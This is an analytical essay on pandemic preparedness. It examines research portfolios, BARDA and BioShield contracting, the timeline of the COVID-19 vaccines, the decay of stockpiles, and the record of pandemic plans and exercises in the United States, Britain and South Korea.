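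With q at 5%, a single line will probably fail, but fifty lines will probably include at least one that helps. This result depends on the lines being independent. In the third column of the table below, every line depends on one shared assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each line has a 10% chance of being useful if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false, so its overall chance is still 5%.

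| Number of lines | Independent | One shared assumption | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

The shared assumption limits the total chance of success to 50%, however many lines the funder adds. The two successful mRNA vaccines were correlated in this way because both relied on the same altered spike protein. A funding committee can also create correlation without noticing, by choosing twenty projects that all look promising under the same theory.

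Splitting a fixed budget among projects helps when extra money for one project soon stops raising its chance of being useful. That is often true of research on unknown threats, because no amount of coronavirus research will make a coronavirus vaccine work against influenza. But splitting the budget as finely as possible is not always best. If the whole budget would give one project a 50% chance of being useful, and a tenth of the money gives a tenth of the chance, then with ten projects at 5% each there is only a 40% chance that at least one is useful.

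Arrow reached a similar conclusion without the formula. Researchers know little at first about which approach is best, so they should start with a wide variety and drop the weaker ones as results come in. Trying many approaches also costs least at that stage. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch, also of RAND, noted that a new military aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, which perhaps put parallel development beyond even the government's means.

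### How often research finds an unplanned use

The values of a and q above are made up, and nobody has measured them for emergencies. Several large studies have measured a related quantity, which is how often inventors later draw on research funded for another purpose.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) links NIH grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the drug and biotechnology company patents that cited them. NIH may give more money to fields that were about to produce inventions anyway, so the study uses differences in funding that come from NIH's rules. Review committees rank proposals against others in the same committee, and NIH's institutes fund proposals in order of rank until the money runs out, so two equally promising fields can receive different amounts. An extra $10 million for a field led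 to about 2.7 more company patents. Roughly half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding concerned a disease other than the one the grant was for.

That is good evidence that medical research crosses disease boundaries, and the study's design shows that the citations are not just coincidental. But much work remains between a patent and a remedy that works in an emergency, and the study did not measure time saved.

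In *The dual frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) studied science as a whole by counting the citation steps between each of 32 million research papers and the nearest of 4.8 million US patents. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away, and a paper cited by that paper is two. Among papers cited at least once, 80% led eventually to a patent, and 61% of patents led back to a paper. The typical distance was two to four steps.

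The 80% figure is weak evidence because scientists cite one another so densely that a chain of three or four citations can join works with little in common, and some citations are only a courtesy. The distances are more informative. They suggest that most useful science contributes through other science, as Arrow supposed, which makes its eventual use hard to predict and its funders hard to reward.

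The closest evidence on emergencies comes from the Second World War. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush directed, contracted with universities and companies for work on radar, penicillin and many other projects. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes how the office worked. It wanted results that soldiers could use before the war ended, so it mostly paid for work that applied existing science and left fundamental questions for later. Alexander Fleming had noticed penicillin in 1928, and a team at Oxford had shown in 1940 that it cured infected mice. The American programme's main contribution was working out how to mass-produce it.

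Bush concluded that the war had used up a stock of knowledge that peacetime science would have to replenish, and in 1945 he urged the government to keep funding research. He had a stake in that funding. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian research organisation, points out that he feared peace would break up the large corps of scientists he had recruited. The dates for penicillin do not depend on his testimony, though. They also show that a discovery can achieve little by itself, since penicillin lay almost unused for a decade.

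*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used records of all the inventions that OSRD funded during the war and found that places with more of this research became centres of invention, an effect still visible in the 1970s. This research was applied and directed from above, so unplanned benefits do not come only from basic research.

### Hindsight, other uses for the money, and missions

Any successful vaccine can be traced back to some obscure experiment, because every invention builds on earlier work, but this method leaves out the obscure experiments that led nowhere. The result also depends on how far back the researcher looks. Two studies from the 1960s reached very different results, each of which suited the sponsoring agency's budget. Sherwin and Isenson (1967), reporting on the Pentagon's Project Hindsight, traced about twenty weapon systems back roughly twenty years and classed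 0.3% of some 700 contributing advances as undirected basic research. A study for the National Science Foundation a year later, known as TRACES, followed five civilian innovations back about fifty years and put the share of research without a practical mission at about 70%.

Counting forward from every grant avoids the problem. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) does this for 365,380 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 31% of the grants produced a paper that a patent later cited, and about 8% led directly to a patent. Success stories leave out the more than two-thirds of grants that produced no paper cited in a patent, but the successes are still too common to be the work of a few lucky laboratories.

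Even research with a good chance of being useful may be a poor use of money. The same $100 million could pay for nurses, or for vial factories that would shorten a later pandemic more reliably. Arrow agreed that governments should fund research until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere, but he doubted that anyone could calculate this. He suggested that the best available guide was the rate of return on past research. That guide is especially poor for emergencies, because a programme may have no return for forty years and then an enormous one. The objection can therefore be answered fairly only by comparing research with particular alternatives, using the same assumed emergencies for each.

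Some critics would keep funding research but direct the money towards stated goals. Sarewitz (2016), in *Saving Science*, called the belief that useful knowledge flows from scientists' free curiosity a beautiful lie. He credited much of the research behind computers, jet aircraft and the internet to the US Defense Department, a demanding customer with problems to solve. Atkinson (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee, asked the country to end the dominance of basic research on topics scientists choose themselves, arguing that competition with China requires a different approach.

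The history of COVID-19 vaccines partly supports these critics. The researchers who stabilised the RSV and MERS proteins wanted vaccines and chose their questions accordingly, but they could not foresee which virus would make the work urgent. Nelson's later view is consistent with this. He gave up the idea that basic researchers ignore practical uses after studying the invention of the transistor, and came to think that most modern science, including most university science, belongs to fields with a practical purpose. The political scientist Donald Stokes named such work "Pasteur's Quadrant". When surveyed, company research managers mostly named fields of this type as the most helpful to them.

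Li and colleagues found that NIH grants for research on a named disease were about as likely to lead to patents as grants that mentioned none, so a funder gains little by insisting on either kind. Mission-driven research does carry a risk that curiosity-driven research does not, because if its sponsors choose the wrong target, every project under the mission fails. No one had asked the economists who studied the Depression to prepare for the 2008 crisis, and a sponsor in 1963 would have had no reason to.

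### Preparing for families of threats

The prototype pathogen approach, which Graham and Corbett used for coronaviruses, lies between open-ended research and preparation for a named disease. To extend it to other virus families, researchers would identify the protein that a vaccine should target in one or two members of each family and take a candidate vaccine through early trials. This is feasible because CEPI counts only about 25 virus families known to infect people, whereas there are too many possible viruses to study each one.

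In the formula, a prototype has a higher value of a than general biology and covers more emergencies than a vaccine for one virus. The risk is that related viruses may behave differently. Yellow fever and dengue viruses belong to the same genus, and an excellent yellow fever vaccine has existed since the 1930s. But no regulator licensed a dengue vaccine until 2015, and that one made severe disease more likely in people who had never had dengue. MERS was a fortunate prototype for COVID-19 because the same two prolines could be inserted into both viruses' spike proteins.

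The 100 Days Mission, which CEPI proposed in 2021 and the G7 adopted that June, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The G7 version also covers tests and treatments. In 2024, advisers to the World Health Organization reviewed 1,652 pathogens in 28 virus families and one group of bacteria. They recommended that funders support research on whole families, using prototypes, instead of concentrating on a short list of pathogens already known to be deadly.

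A government can afford this research. *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas et al., 2018) estimates that taking at least one vaccine for each of 11 known diseases through early human trials would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, allowing for candidates that fail. The US government spent about ten times that amount on doses of mRNA COVID-19 vaccines alone. Covering the remaining families would add to the cost.

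No developer has yet taken a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus from genetic sequence to authorisation in 100 days. The closest test involved a known virus. In early 2025, Ugandan health officials began a trial of a candidate vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak. They vaccinated contacts of patients. The trial could start that quickly because developers had already made the vaccine and doses were in the country, though the vaccine had not yet been proven to work.

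The US government, the largest funder of the earlier work, has since narrowed the range of vaccine methods it supports. In May 2025 the health department announced a $500 million programme based on one older method, inactivating whole viruses with a chemical, and planned the first trials of its universal influenza vaccine for 2026. In August 2025 it began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Whole-virus vaccines have a long record against influenza, but if the method works badly for the next virus, as formalin inactivation did for RSV in the 1960s, every vaccine in the new programme will have the same fault.

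## Contracts, factories and stockpiles arranged in advance

The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not authorise it until December. In those nine months, the company needed factories, a buyer and about 30,000 more volunteers. The US government had been trying since 2004 to arrange such things before an emergency, mainly through BARDA and through Project BioShield, a fund for buying medical products that protect against attacks.

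### What BioShield and BARDA buy

After the attacks of 2001, Congress decided to guarantee a buyer for products such as anthrax treatments, which might otherwise have none. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 allows the US health department to promise to buy a product up to eight years before it expects delivery, and Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the first ten years. In the Congressional Research Service's May 2011 report, *Project BioShield*, the two largest orders still standing were 29 million doses of anthrax vaccine for $691 million and 20 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine for $505 million.

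A guaranteed buyer does not help a company whose product fails in testing. Under the original Act, the government paid a company only when it delivered a substantial part of the order. BioShield's first contract, worth $879 million, went to a small company called VaxGen in 2004 for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a milestone, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006.

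Congress created BARDA in December 2006 in response to problems with BioShield's purchasing. BARDA pays for the expensive stage between laboratory research and a finished product, including human trials and production methods, and manages BioShield's purchases. The law that created BARDA also let companies receive up to half of a BioShield contract's value before delivery, as they met agreed milestones.

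The most important part of the 2004 Act for COVID-19 was probably the government's power to allow emergency use of an unapproved product if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA used this power to authorise both mRNA vaccines. Unlike a stockpile, the power doesn't need replacing every few years, though the procedures around it can deteriorate. BioShield also set up a fast review for research grants, which ordinarily took 9 to 18 months to fund. According to the Congressional Research Service, grants under the fast review took 3 to 9 months until 2009, when all four of that year's grants took 18 to 20 months.

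### How a standing contract saves time

Under ordinary federal rules, an agency buying something writes a specification, invites bids, compares them and negotiates terms. If it already has a suitable contract with a company, officials have done most of this work and only need to add a task and the money for it. On 11 February 2020, 32 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence, Johnson & Johnson (2020) announced that BARDA would help fund its COVID-19 vaccine under an existing agreement between them.

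Moderna's earlier federal awards helped it in another way. In September 2016, Moderna (2016) announced a BARDA award for a Zika vaccine, $8 million at first and up to $125 million if BARDA took up every option. The money went towards human trials, vaccine formulation and manufacturing capacity, and none of it produced a Zika vaccine in time to matter. It did give the company practice in making and testing mRNA vaccines. (The $148 million that Lalani and colleagues count for this award is close to $125 million adjusted for inflation, so they appear to have counted the maximum and not the amount spent.)

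Moderna had also been working with NIH since 2017 on making vaccines quickly. KFF Health News' *Government-Funded Scientists Laid the Groundwork for Billion-Dollar Vaccines* reports that in January 2020 the partners were preparing a demonstration trial against Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats. When they learned on 7 January that the outbreak in China was caused by a coronavirus, they immediately agreed to switch the trial to the coronavirus.

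BARDA's money for the COVID-19 vaccine came later, under a new contract. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA expands Moderna partnership for COVID-19 vaccine production* (2020) dates that contract to 16 April, a month after the first dose, and notes that support from NIH and CEPI had started the work. Moderna's first trial therefore did not have to wait for a BARDA contract.

Sanofi, a French drug company, had also worked with BARDA before the pandemic. Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS and companies partner to develop coronavirus treatment and vaccine* (2020) describes a partnership dating from 2004, which the two extended to COVID-19 in February 2020. The table compares four companies.

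| Company | BARDA's first agreement on a COVID-19 vaccine | Progress by late January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | 11 February 2020 | Large trial under way |
| Sanofi (with GSK) | February 2020 | Early trials only |
| Moderna | 16 April 2020 | Authorised in December |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | None for development | Authorised in December |

The two companies with the earliest agreements finished behind the other two. Four companies using three vaccine methods are too small and varied a group to isolate the effect of the agreements, and Johnson & Johnson might have been even slower without its agreement. But early contracts did not determine the order in which the companies finished. Pfizer could do without one because it was rich enough to pay for development itself, so it had standing capacity that BARDA had done little to build.

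Agencies also saved time with a looser kind of contract, the "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from the ordinary purchasing rules. Johnson & Johnson's agreement was one. *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that three departments committed at least $12.5 billion through such agreements in about a year of the pandemic, 71% of it for vaccines. The agreements made up 23% of the departments' COVID-19 commitments, compared with 2% of all their commitments in 2019. Officials gave speed as their main reason, but this is testimony from the people who chose the method, not a measurement. The agreements also received less scrutiny, and the departments misreported at least $1.6 billion of the total.

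### From the first dose to authorisation

| Date in 2020 | Days after first dose | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 0 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 16 April | 31 | BARDA awards Moderna up to $483 million |
| 15 May | 60 | The government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | 133 | Moderna's large trial begins |
| 11 August | 148 | The government orders 100 million doses |
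| 16 November | 245 | Moderna announces its first efficacy result |
| 18 December | 277 | The FDA authorises the vaccine |

Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments, backed six vaccines. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccine work by the end of 2020. The partnership did not exist before the crisis, so any time its funding saved counts against the claim that readiness explains the speed.

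Overlapping the trials saved some of that time. A vaccine normally goes through three phases of human testing, from a small safety trial to a trial in thousands of people that tests whether it prevents disease. Companies usually stop between phases to study the results. One company told GAO that reviewing its phase 2 data before starting phase 3 would normally take six months, but took three weeks for COVID-19. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1.

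Earlier work made some of this overlap acceptable. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of vaccines made with its platform and judged that it did not need new ones. All six companies told GAO that, because of experience with their platforms, they did not have to repeat some steps.

Money shortened other steps. BioSpace's *Moderna Nabs $483 Million from BARDA to Support COVID-19 Vaccine Program* reported in April that Moderna planned to use the award to hire up to 150 people and go from two factory shifts a day on weekdays to three shifts a day, seven days a week. Moderna said its large trial could begin as soon as the autumn, according to Reuters' *Moderna receives $483 million BARDA award for COVID-19 vaccine development*. The trial began in July, a day after Moderna announced up to $472 million more from BARDA for a larger trial than it had first planned.

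### Making doses before the results

At-risk manufacturing means making a product before anyone knows whether it works, and accepting the loss if it does not. It makes doses available sooner after authorisation but does not speed up the authorisation itself. In August 2020, three months before the first efficacy result, the US government agreed to pay Moderna up to $1.525 billion for 100 million doses, with an option on 400 million more.

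Suppose manufacturing costs M and the vaccine has a chance s of working. Starting early brings the doses t months sooner, and each month is worth L. If the vaccine works, the buyer would have paid M anyway, so only a failure wastes money. Starting early is worthwhile when

s × t × L > (1 − s) × M

With M at $1.525 billion, s at 6% and L at the invented $50 billion a month from the previous section, the early start pays for itself if it brings the doses about two weeks sooner. The 6% is the historical success rate that Kiszewski and colleagues cite for vaccines entering development, but by August the odds were much better because the early trials had gone well. The calculation strongly favours starting early, yet governments rarely do so, partly because L is small in an ordinary year.

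Funding could not make up for a shortage of factories. Most vaccine plants were already busy before the pandemic, and one plant that made COVID-19 vaccines waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

### Volunteers and infections

Moderna could use clinics for its large trial that NIH had paid to test HIV vaccines and other ways of preventing HIV. NIH had built these networks since the 1990s, and in July 2020 it combined them with others into the COVID-19 Prevention Network. The HIV vaccines they tested had failed, but the clinics had trained staff, laboratories and ties to local communities. Moderna enrolled 30,420 people in 88 days. Pfizer started its trial on the same day as Moderna, relied mainly on sites and contractors it hired itself,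 and had enrolled more than 43,000 people by mid-November. A large company could evidently match the public networks, but Moderna had never run a trial of this size and probably could not have matched them alone.

The trial also had to wait for people to fall ill. Researchers compare the number of cases among people who received the vaccine with the number among those who received a placebo, so they need enough cases for the difference to be convincing. If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases occur in the placebo group, and the wait is roughly

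months = cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × monthly rate of illness)

Moderna's trial plan required 151 cases and assumed that 0.75% of the placebo group would fall ill in six months. At that rate, with 15,000 people on placebo, reaching 151 cases would have taken about eight months. The actual rate was nearly four times as high because the epidemic in the United States was out of control, which cut the wait to about two months.

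Luck may not account for all six months, because the time saved by the high infection rate depends on how many cases the FDA would have required. The plan allowed for a first analysis at 53 cases, which would have taken about three months to reach at the lower rate and three weeks at the actual one. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, so an even higher infection rate would hardly have brought authorisation forward. The high rate saved less than a month if the FDA would have acted on 53 cases, and about six months if it would have insisted on all 151.

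These estimates can't be combined to show how much each factor contributed to the nine months. The five months saved between phases comes from one unnamed company, and the estimate for infections depends on a decision the FDA never had to make. The only evidence on the standing contracts is what officials have said, and the Pfizer comparison suggests that the trial networks could be replaced by spending more money. Still, most of the measurable time savings after March came from money, overlap and infections, none of which existed in January. Readiness explains the first 66 days much better than the next 277. In the later period, it mainly made the shortcuts safer, because developers already knew how their platforms behaved in animals and people.

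### What it costs to keep a stock

A prepared stock shrinks unless somebody keeps paying for it. Depreciation is the share lost each year to expiry, staff turnover, obsolescence or neglect. If S is this year's stock, d the rate of depreciation and I the new investment, then

next year's stock = (1 − d) × S + I

To keep the stock's value constant, annual spending (I) must equal the fraction lost each year (d) times the stock's value (S). A government that wants to hold a stock worth $500 million and loses a fifth of it each year must spend $100 million a year to maintain it.

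In 2007, for example, BioShield ordered 20 million doses of smallpox vaccine from Bavarian Nordic for $505 million, or about $25 each. The table shows the yearly cost of keeping that many doses in stock at that price, for different shelf lives. These costs are probably somewhat too high, because the first contract also covered development.

| Shelf life | Depreciation (d) | Doses to replace each year | Yearly cost |
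|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 6.7 million | $168 million |
| 5 years | 20% | 4 million | $101 million |
| 10 years | 10% | 2 million | $51 million |

BioShield had an average of $559 million a year to cover all the threats on its list. With a three-year shelf life, this one vaccine would have taken 30% of that.

The equation assumes a steady loss, which is realistic only if the government spreads its purchases over time, because doses that arrive together expire together. With d at 33% and no new purchases, the equation predicts that almost 6 million of the 20 million doses would remain after three years. If all the doses were the same age, none would remain.

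By 2011 Congress had also taken $1.461 billion, more than a quarter of the original sum, from the BioShield fund for other purposes. Much of this was sensible, since about two-thirds went to BARDA to develop new products. But that money was no longer available to replace expiring stock, which the Congressional Research Service was already listing as an issue for Congress.

### How the reserves and factories failed

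By the time mpox, a relative of smallpox, began to spread in the United States in May 2022, nearly all of the 20 million doses had expired. About 2,400 were usable, enough for 1,200 people. Officials had deliberately put off replacing the frozen doses while Bavarian Nordic developed a freeze-dried version that would last longer. This choice was consistent with the equation, since a longer shelf life lowers d, but the new version was not ready when the outbreak came. The government also owned a large supply of unbottled vaccine in Denmark, and hundreds of thousands of finished doses sat there until the FDA had inspected the plant that filled the vials. The stockpile still held more than 100 million doses of an older smallpox vaccine, but that one contains a live virus that can multiply in the body, which makes it dangerous for people with weakened immunity, and many of those at risk from mpox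 had HIV.

The mask reserve shrank through use. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the national stockpile distributed about 100 million masks and respirators, including three-quarters of its N95 respirators, the close-fitting type that hospital staff need. The government never replaced most of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks, together about 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials estimated the country would need in a year of severe pandemic. Maintaining a stockpile therefore includes replacing what a crisis uses up, after public interest has faded.

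The ventilator programme had a contract but never built up a stock. In 2010 BARDA hired Newport, a small manufacturer, to design a cheap portable ventilator, and planned to buy up to 40,000. A larger company, Covidien, bought Newport in 2012 and got out of the contract two years later, when the penalties for leaving were too small to deter it. BARDA started again with Philips, which won FDA clearance for its design in 2019 and agreed to supply 10,000 machines by 2022. Philips had delivered none when COVID-19 arrived, ten years after the first contract.

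The most expensive failure involved three factories that the health department contracted with in 2012 to keep vaccine capacity ready, one of them run by Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore. Each was supposed to supply at least 50 million finished doses within four months of an influenza pandemic. In 2020 BARDA turned to these plants because it feared that private customers would take the space. Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed* reports that BARDA gave two existing partners nearly $900 million without inviting other bids.

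In early 2021, ingredients from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's at the Emergent plant and ruined up to 15 million doses. A congressional investigation later found that quality failures at Emergent had led to the destruction of material for nearly 400 million doses, six times as many as all companies had delivered to the government by the end of January 2021.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) distinguishes capacity (buildings and equipment) from capability (skilled staff, materials and quality control). The sites had capacity, but an internal review by the health department found that they never developed the capability to produce quickly at large scale, because neither the department nor other manufacturers gave them enough regular work. Before the pandemic they mostly made small batches. The standing contract saved BARDA the months a tender would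 have taken, but a tender might have exposed this weakness. The damage to the national programme was limited because Moderna and Pfizer did not depend on the plant.

The department has since replaced the programme with one that gives private manufacturers stronger incentives to take part. When GAO reviewed the plans, the new programme had no lasting source of funds. The department had also said in 2022 that it had only half the contracting staff it needed.

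### The end of BARDA's mRNA projects

In August 2025, the health department began to wind down 22 BARDA mRNA projects meant to advance vaccines against influenza and other respiratory viruses before the next pandemic. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. He said the department would move the money to methods that keep working as viruses mutate. The department let some nearly completed contracts finish.

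Rick Bright, who directed BARDA when it signed the first COVID-19 vaccine agreements, predicted "severe consequences, measured in lost lives" when the country next needs a vaccine quickly, according to Nautilus' *A Brief History of mRNA Vaccines* (2025). Bright had helped build the programme he was defending, but the evidence mostly supports him. Kennedy was right that protection against infection faded within months and weakened against new variants. But protection against severe illness lasted longer, and that is what prevents deaths in the first year of a pandemic. Mutation is a problem for any vaccine aimed at the same viral protein, and mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to update.

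Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, offered a better argument for the decision. He said mRNA vaccines had lost the public's trust, and a vaccine that people refuse is of little use however fast it arrives. That is a reason to develop alternatives as well, but a weaker reason to give up the fastest method available, since many people would still take an mRNA vaccine in an emergency.

In a separate decision in May 2025, the department cancelled awards worth up to $766 million for Moderna's vaccines against pandemic influenza. CEPI agreed that December to replace a little of the money, with up to $54 million for a large trial of the company's bird flu vaccine, planned for early 2026.

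## Pandemic plans, exercises and readiness scores

Governments write pandemic plans mainly to shorten the decision lag, the time officials spend in a crisis working out what to do and who may do it. By 2019 the United States and Britain had been writing and rehearsing such plans for more than a decade, and a new international index ranked them first and second for readiness. A year later both had recorded more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries. On its face, this is strong evidence against the claim that readiness makes a response fast.

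### How a plan could save time

An official who hears of a new disease must judge whether it is serious, find out who has the power to act, get an order drafted and reach the people who will carry it out. Planners can do part of each job beforehand. They can agree on a trigger, such as confirmed spread between people in two countries, so that officials can check whether it has been met instead of debating how serious the disease is. They can name the person who decides and draft the order with only the date and the disease left blank. They can also hold exercises, in which people act out an imaginary emergency and learn whom to call.

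Days saved this way are valuable because an epidemic grows by multiplication:

infections at the decision = infections at the start × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days. Officials who take 12 days to act face 1,600 infections, compared with 400 if a plan cuts the delay to six days.

A gap at any step in the chain can cancel the time saved at the others, since a drafted order has no effect if nobody has the authority to sign it. Triggers are also hard to set, because a low threshold produces false alarms. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, warns that false alarms make people less willing to believe later warnings.

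### American plans and the power to carry them out

In November 2005, with a deadly bird flu spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, mostly for vaccines and antiviral drugs. A follow-up plan in 2006 gave federal agencies more than 300 tasks. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, added guidance on when to close schools, which sorted pandemics into five categories by the share of patients who die. If the share was 1% or more, CDC recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks. If it was between 0.1% and 1%, CDC advised communities to consider closing them for up to four weeks.

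Such a trigger works only if somebody can measure the number it depends on. Hallett's report puts the fatality ratio of COVID-19 at between 0.5% and 1%, but estimates in early 2020 ranged from under 1% to over 3%, because nobody knew how many mild cases had gone untested. By then CDC had replaced the table with a more flexible framework, which needed much the same information.

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases. They finished it in 2016 and included new coronaviruses by name, so American planners had considered more than influenza. For each stage of an outbreak, they listed agencies to involve and questions to ask, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment. A checklist keeps officials from forgetting something,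 but someone with authority still has to answer the questions and act on the answers.

When Politico published the playbook in March 2020, the Trump administration said newer policies had replaced it. Newer plans did exist, and GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes a range of them from the health, defence, homeland security and agriculture departments. The health department had tested two of these plans in August 2019, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Over four days, staff from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to an imaginary influenza from China that was forecast to kill 586,000 Americans.

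The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), found that the plans put HHS in charge of the response, but that it had no means of directing other departments or paying them for their help. HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as the new virus was identified, and it probably could not draw on the government's disaster fund, because the law does not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. Officials were also unsure how to use the law that lets the government direct private manufacturers in an emergency. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) kept their information on different computer systems and sent the White House separate briefings. State officials did not know whom to ask for supplies.

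Much of this happened again a few months later. Congress approved the first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, in early March 2020, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case. President Trump moved leadership of the response from the health secretary to the vice-president in late February, and FEMA took over coordination in March.

HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons. This criticism is partly unfair, because the final report is dated January 2020, the month the virus reached the United States, and only Congress or the president could have fixed the largest problems. But participants in earlier exercises in the same series had also been confused about the disaster law, so the department had already seen this weakness.

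The Crimson Contagion exercise also left out the early weeks, when a plan should save the most time. It started 47 days after the first fictional US case, when the health secretary had already declared an emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. In the COVID-19 pandemic, day 47 was 7 March 2020. Participants therefore did not rehearse the early decisions or the first weeks of testing. In 2020, the United States lost most of February to delays in testing.

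### Britain's plan for influenza

Hallett concluded that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic." The inquiry she chairs can compel witnesses and documents, and its first report draws on more than 200 witness statements.

British officials planned around what they called reasonable worst-case scenarios. In the 2019 national risk assessment, the scenario for pandemic influenza assumed 820,000 deaths. The scenario for any other new infectious disease assumed 200, because officials had modelled it on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which spread much less easily. The assessment included no scenario with a death toll between these two, such as that of COVID-19, which had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023.

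The only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials had never updated it. They had written it for influenza but expected to be able to adapt it to other respiratory diseases. They assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through the country, so they planned to cope with the consequences, including 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths within 15 weeks. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised a national lockdown, for which officials had no guidelines.

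Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that this aim was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. He was probably right, although he had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited. He had been responsible for it himself, though, since July 2018. A coronavirus plan with the same aim would have given nobody a reason to build a large testing system, while an influenza plan that aimed to stop the spread might have led to laboratories and contact tracers that also worked for COVID-19.

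Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said it did not have the staff to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the biggest predictable pandemic threat, and that nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale. But she argues that officials could have foreseen a deadly coronavirus that spread widely, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could kill.

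Officials had also seen many of the weaknesses during their own exercises. Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, involved more than 950 people and simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and drew 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, work on 14 of them was still incomplete. The board that ministers had set up to act on the lessons did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett found that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway.

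After Cygnus, officials had drafted a law for an influenza pandemic, which saved time when they adapted it for COVID-19. Parliament passed the resulting Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. Most of the other lessons called for people, beds or equipment, which a written plan could not supply. Preparations for a disorderly exit from the European Union also helped. Ministers said these had given them about 15,000 extra staff they could redeploy, and the government held larger stocks of critical medicines.

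### Tests in South Korea and the United States

British officials had missed a chance to learn from South Korea, which did better. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, in which an imaginary MERS outbreak grew to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled a real MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing paper on South Korea. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the paper. The department acknowledged in a September 2020 review that understanding Asian countries' responses more fully might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

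South Korea's MERS outbreak began in May 2015, when an infected traveller returned from the Middle East. The virus spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38, and officials quarantined about 17,000. Afterwards the government created an emergency route for approving diagnostic tests. According to Hallett, it also added spare isolation beds and developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In December 2019, by coincidence, South Korean disease experts rehearsed a response to an unexplained pneumonia in a family returning from China.

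On 27 January 2020, a week after the country's first COVID-19 case, health officials met representatives of about 20 companies, asked them to develop tests and promised rapid approval. The table compares what followed with events in the United States.

| Event in 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| Regulator authorises the first test | 4 February | 4 February |
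| Most of the intended laboratories have a working test | 7 February | Late February |
| Regulator authorises a test from a private manufacturer | 4 February | 12 March |

The two regulators authorised their first tests on the same day, so approval does not explain the delay in the United States. A lack of warning does not explain it either, since CDC had learned of the outbreak in China on 30 December 2019, according to HSGAC (2022), a report by the majority on the Senate's homeland security committee.

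The delay came from the test kits, which CDC made and began sending to state and local laboratories in the first week of February. Within days, many of those laboratories found that one of the three components gave positive results for samples containing no virus. CDC announced the problem on 12 February but did not tell laboratories until 26 February that they could leave out the faulty component. Investigators later found contamination in one component and a design flaw in another.

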